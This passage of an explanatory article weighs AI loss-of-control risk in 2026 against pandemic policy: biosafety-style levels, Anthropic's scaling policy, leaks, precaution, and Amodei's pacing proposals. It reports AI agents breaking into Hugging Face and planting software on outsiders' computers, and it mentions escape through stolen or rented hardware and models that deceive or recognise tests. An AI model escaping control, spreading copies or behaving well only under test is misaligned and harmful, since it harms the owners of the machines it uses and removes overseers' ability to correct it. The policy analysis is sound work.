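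Running on stolen hardware is the obvious way for an AI system to escape a provider's control, and both Guan and colleagues and Zhou and Freeman studied it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told ABC News that an AI system could also rent computing power from a cloud company, and that the people paying might not know it was there. But the cheap devices that are easiest to steal run models slowly, and the models that fit on them are much weaker than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. A swarm like the one Amodei describes would need both frontier-level ability and hardware that no provider could switch off, which is harder to achieve than either alone.

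Zhou and Freeman's research, published a month after the essay, supported part of his case. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticized it sharply. He told Reuters that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis, and found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a worm that could improvise and had no central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario reasonable to consider but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

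By early December 2026, no botnet of the kind Amodei described had become public. This is weak evidence against him, since the 6-to-12-month window he gave runs from March to September 2027. He also forecast what a swarm *could* do, so he wouldn't be proved wrong even if no swarm disrupted the internet in 2027. Zhou and Freeman's forecast about small models is easier to check. Researchers can settle it at the end of December by giving the newest small models the test that GLM-5.2 passed.

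## What has policy borrowed from pandemics for a risk that cannot be forecast?

Nobody can say reliably how likely loss of control is, but governments and companies still have to decide what to do about it. Public health officials face a similar problem when they prepare for a disease that nobody has identified yet, and people who write AI policy have borrowed from them. The borrowed rules have worked best at getting companies to plan their response to a danger in advance, and worst when somebody had to measure the danger first.

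### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion".

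The sentence is about priority. It contains no probability, policy recommendation or claim that AI behaves like a disease. Someone could think extinction by AI is far less likely than another pandemic and still sign it, because extinction would be so much worse or because so few people work on preventing it. But the Center itself blurred the difference between the priority of the risk and its size by headlining its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size.

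In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the statement in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She called for a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, similar to the UN's climate panel (ANSA, 2023). Her remedy came from climate policy rather than public health. It suits a poorly understood risk because a panel can start collecting evidence before anyone has a forecast.

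Critics reject the ranking because pandemics and nuclear weapons have killed people, whereas extinction by AI is a conjecture with no past cases. TechTarget reported at the time that some critics also argue society should first deal with the harm AI already does, such as making biased decisions.

The lack of past cases makes both this ranking and a lower one hard to support with numbers. Whether the statement draws effort away from present harms depends on the policy. Outside testing and compulsory incident reports could help with both bias and loss of control, but research on shutting down agents does not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program.

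### Safety levels for germs and for models

American laboratories that handle dangerous microbes follow four biosafety levels, each with stricter precautions than the last. In September 2023, Anthropic introduced AI safety levels "modeled loosely after" them as part of a voluntary framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Level | Microbes | AI models, in Anthropic's 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
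| 1 | Do not normally make healthy adults ill | Pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Moderate hazard, such as salmonella | Show early signs of dangerous abilities |
| 3 | Can cause serious disease through the air, such as tuberculosis | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act autonomously to a limited degree |
| 4 | Deadly and often untreatable, such as Ebola | Left undefined |

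The levels were if-then rules that required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place once a model passed a certain threshold of ability. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment if its safeguards fell behind, and in *Responsible Capability Scaling* it called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

It was sensible to borrow this approach for a risk that nobody can forecast, because a laboratory doesn't have to predict whether it will ever receive a sample of Ebola to know what to do if one arrives. Anthropic (2026) reports that the rules pushed it to build better filters to block help with weapons, and that it activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California,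 New York and the European Union.

Deciding which level applies is difficult. Biologists usually assign a level to a microbe they have already identified, and they know roughly how it spreads, how often it kills and whether a vaccine exists. An AI company tries to find out what a model can do after making it. In 2023, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new car model might spontaneously develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost.

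Biologists sometimes have to choose precautions for a microbe before they know much about it, as they did in early 2020 with the virus that causes COVID-19. Its resemblance to the SARS virus helped them choose. A new AI model also resembles earlier ones, but the resemblance is less helpful when abilities can rise steeply from one model to the next.

By 2026, Anthropic had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The threshold for automating AI research was also hard to judge. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided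 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic rewrote the policy that month. The newest version as of early December, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and keeps the safety levels only as names for the safeguards on existing models. Anthropic decided that fixed lists of precautions were "overly rigid" for future models, and it now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. For example, a company that relies heavily on AI systems should argue convincingly that those systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

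An argument can cover dangers that nobody listed in advance, but its strength is harder to inspect than a laboratory's air filters, because competent people can disagree about it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge the arguments.

Anthropic also changed its promise to pause. Governments and funders can punish a laboratory that ignores its biosafety level, whatever rival laboratories are doing. Only Anthropic enforces its own levels, and it now argues that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It promises to delay highly capable models where necessary if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk. Otherwise, it may pause but has not promised to. The worry about competitors is reasonable, but every company can make the same argument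 about the others.

Some of the higher precautions may also be impossible for any company to take alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found the security needed to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The equivalent in biology would be requiring a level 4 laboratory before anyone knew how to build one.

### Dangerous experiments and leaks

In 2011, two research teams announced that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn what might make the virus cause a human pandemic. Critics thought the knowledge wasn't worth the risk of an accident, and from 2014 to 2017 the US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind, known as gain-of-function research.

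The Center for AI Safety applies the same term to deliberately training a harmful AI system to study it, and warns that such work could create new hazards. In both cases there is a real conflict of interest, because researchers get the knowledge while outsiders bear part of the risk. Much of the best evidence about loss of control comes from experiments of this kind, including those with the models trained on insecure code and the worm that spread across 33 virtual machines.

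However, the altered flu was potentially worse than anything circulating among people, whereas a small model that researchers have trained to give villainous answers is usually much less capable than models that millions of people already use. It also can't spread without the ability and the means. The comparison fits better when somebody removes a frontier model's safeguards and gives it a hacking task, as OpenAI did in July 2026. IST found that the incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer shared three conditions: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet.

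AI companies can't skip tests of a model's full abilities as easily as biologists can skip a particular flu experiment, because a test with the safeguards on may not reveal what the model could do without them. A funding ban is therefore a poor fit for AI. The more useful lesson is that containment should be ready for the worst plausible result before the experiment begins.

Such containment is meant to prevent laboratory leaks. In 1979, a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, which killed at least 66 people. The Center for AI Safety cites this leak, along with Chernobyl, to show that catastrophes happen even without strong competitive pressure. It also warns that AI systems could leak to the public or be stolen.

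An AI "leak" can mean the release of a model's files. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta had offered them to approved researchers. The files did nothing until people ran them, but Meta could not get every copy back. A leak can also mean an agent acting outside its test, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. In one of Anthropic's cases, software that a model had put online ran on 15 computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test.

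The Sverdlovsk anthrax release resembles these break-ins more closely than a pandemic does. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so the release harmed outsiders but did not keep spreading. The July agents also reached other people's machines without leaving behind a population of copies. A leak of a system that could replicate would be more like the escape of a contagious virus, and rules designed for accidents like Sverdlovsk might not be enough for it.

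### COVID-19 as a rehearsal

Many people find gradual progress in AI reassuring, because smaller failures should give society time to learn. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, questioned this in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She argued that COVID-19 had come with plenty of warning and that most institutions had wasted it:

- Governments had learned from SARS, but the lessons did not carry over well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms.
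- Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or prepare mass testing.
- Some people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu in March 2020, so anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before there was a consensus and risk looking alarmist.

Krakovna thought AI might be harder still, because the danger is less tangible than a disease. Warnings can work, though. South Korea handled an outbreak of MERS badly in 2015, then changed its rules on emergency tests, and in 2020 it was testing people on a large scale within weeks. International action was much slower. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 appeared.

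The incidents of 2026 give her argument a test within AI. They were warning shots, and they did lead to action:

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| July and early August | A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records |
| 12 September | Amodei called for slower development, and several other industry leaders quickly agreed |
| 29 September | Six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House |
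| 30 November | Anthropic announced a waiting period for new models and other delays |

The accord covers internal controls, audits and company board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but no federal law had followed by early December.

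The warning shots changed what companies said and did within weeks, while the government mostly asked questions and collected promises. Four and a half months is not long for a legislature, but it is a substantial part of the time available if Amodei's 6-to-12-month forecast for a far more dangerous swarm is right.

It is also hard to tell how much effect the incidents had. Before they became public, Amodei already wanted mandatory tests for loss of control, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) shows. In September he added a demand to slow down. His two reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

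A warning shot that does little damage is easy to dismiss, and exaggerating one can do more harm than good. Stix and colleagues worry that calling minor failures "loss of control" will make officials sceptical of a real loss of control. An agreed scale for rating incidents might help. IST has one that runs from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental breakdown of control, and it put the summer's incidents at level 2.

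Public health also shows that people can misread scales. In June 2009, the WHO declared its highest pandemic phase for a swine flu that turned out milder than many had feared. The phases measured how widely the virus had spread, not how severe it was, and critics accused the WHO of raising a false alarm. IST's level 2 similarly depends on what agents did and where, so the public could mistake it for a measure of damage.

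### Three ways to choose

Precaution is one way to act without a forecast. A strict precautionary rule forbids anything that might cause an irreversible catastrophe until someone has shown it to be safe. The rule applies whenever such a catastrophe is possible, so nobody has to agree on how probable it is.

But delay could also have terrible results. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure many others. He also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first if democracies stopped. A strict rule against risking disaster would forbid both building AI and not building it if either might lead to disaster.

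A second method is to compare expected harm, which is the harm of each outcome multiplied by its probability. This counts the harm from acting as well as from not acting, but it requires a probability that experts can't agree on.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a third approach, resilience. They recommend measures that would help under many futures, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease outbreaks. Hospitals likewise stock masks because they help against many respiratory viruses, so nobody has to guess which one will come. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies because this would create single points of failure.

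An example with invented costs shows how the three approaches differ. The figure of 100 stands for the full cost of losing control:

| Policy | Cost if AI would have stayed under control anyway | Cost if people would otherwise have lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on at full speed | 0 | 100 |
| Build resilience | 3 | 60 |
| Stop for many years | 20 | 30 |

Stopping is the best choice under precaution, because its worst result, 30, is better than the worst results of full speed and resilience. Under expected cost, full speed is best if the chance of losing control is below about 7%, resilience is best between 7% and 36%, and stopping is best above that. Resilience is best across a wide range of estimates, so people who disagree widely about the risk could support it.

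That conclusion depends on the figure of 60. If resilience barely helped against a capable system, so that losing control still meant a loss of 95, resilience would not be the best choice at any probability. Full speed would be best below a probability of about 22%, and stopping would be best above it. People who disagree about resilience may therefore disagree less about the chance of disaster than about whether society could recover from one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep enough power to recover, but in a strict loss of control, as Stix and colleagues define it, nobody would be left to do so.

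### Preparing for an emergency

Stix and colleagues also avoid giving a probability. They advise governments and companies to ask where an AI system will work, what it could affect from there, and what it has permission to do. It should then get only the access its task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. A company could give a purchasing agent a card with a $500 limit, for instance, and no authority to open accounts.

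Limiting an AI agent's access as a precaution resembles infection control in hospitals, where staff wear gloves without first estimating the chance that a particular patient is infectious. The limits interfere little with small jobs, but they become a major obstacle when a company wants an agent to run a whole department, because the access that makes the agent useful also makes it dangerous.

Stix and colleagues expect that commercial and military pressure will prevail in many cases. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access that a trigger could cause a loss of control. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could be the trigger, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger completely. People would then have to prevent such triggers indefinitely. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend constant monitoring,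 technical limits on what systems can affect, and emergency plans that officials can carry out quickly.

Their argument that society is very likely to face such a threat eventually is itself a forecast, and it depends on the pressures continuing. The recommendations don't rely on that forecast. A written plan for when OpenAI's staff should stop a test might have prevented the July break-in, whatever the long-run odds of a catastrophe.

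### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that the right choices could make it "very small". He opposes a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

Amodei's first essay, in September, proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when looking for signs of misalignment in the available models would have been like studying human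 psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn more from today's models, which can deceive and cheat, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The November essay turned this into five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
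- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- A new model with significantly greater abilities could not help improve later models for an initial 60 to 90 days.
- Developers would have to match gains in ability with gains in safety and security.

Anthropic has also acted alone. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable, and the wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model from November to January at the earliest and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

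The waiting period looks a little like quarantine, though Amodei doesn't call it that. Quarantine works because doctors know roughly how long symptoms take to appear, so they can set a long enough period. Nobody knows how long it takes to discover that a model is misaligned, and a model that recognises tests could behave well throughout. Fourteen days gives people time to look for problems, but finding none is much weaker evidence about a model than about a traveller.

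In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much these measures would delay AI progress. A 60-to-90-day wait would add about two months before AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months before it can do nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would add about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland considers these figures very uncertain and thinks the last one is slightly too low.

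If the estimates are even roughly right, the waiting periods would be much shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. Regulators could lengthen them, and his power to block unsafe models might add much more time, but nobody can say how much. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because the US lead over China is too short to allow that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver should stop instead of slowing down a little.

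### Who watches the companies?

Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects that banks accept such supervisors only because the law requires them to. He argues that without such a law, evaluators will either earn much less than the people they check and end up applying for jobs at the company, or earn similar salaries from funders who have a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

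Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. He notes that Amodei tends to favour rules that require rivals to do what Anthropic already does. This is a good reason to examine the proposals carefully, though a rule that benefits one company can still reduce the risk.

The November essay's proposal answers part of the objection, because it would require evaluators by law and give the government power to act on bad results. For now, under terms Anthropic announced in October, the company can require narrow redactions in reports by the METR staff it has let in, but it can't veto the reports. Karpf's point about pay and careers would still apply to legally required evaluators unless the government also decided who employed them.

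Karpf would rather the Federal Trade Commission use its existing powers and hold companies liable for the harm their products do. This would also do more for people whom AI is harming now, since they could seek compensation before anyone settles the argument about extinction. Amodei agrees that companies should stay liable even when they comply with safety laws, but thinks liability is not enough without regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low, takes the same view of liability in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters a $1 billion accident much better than a $10 trillion one.
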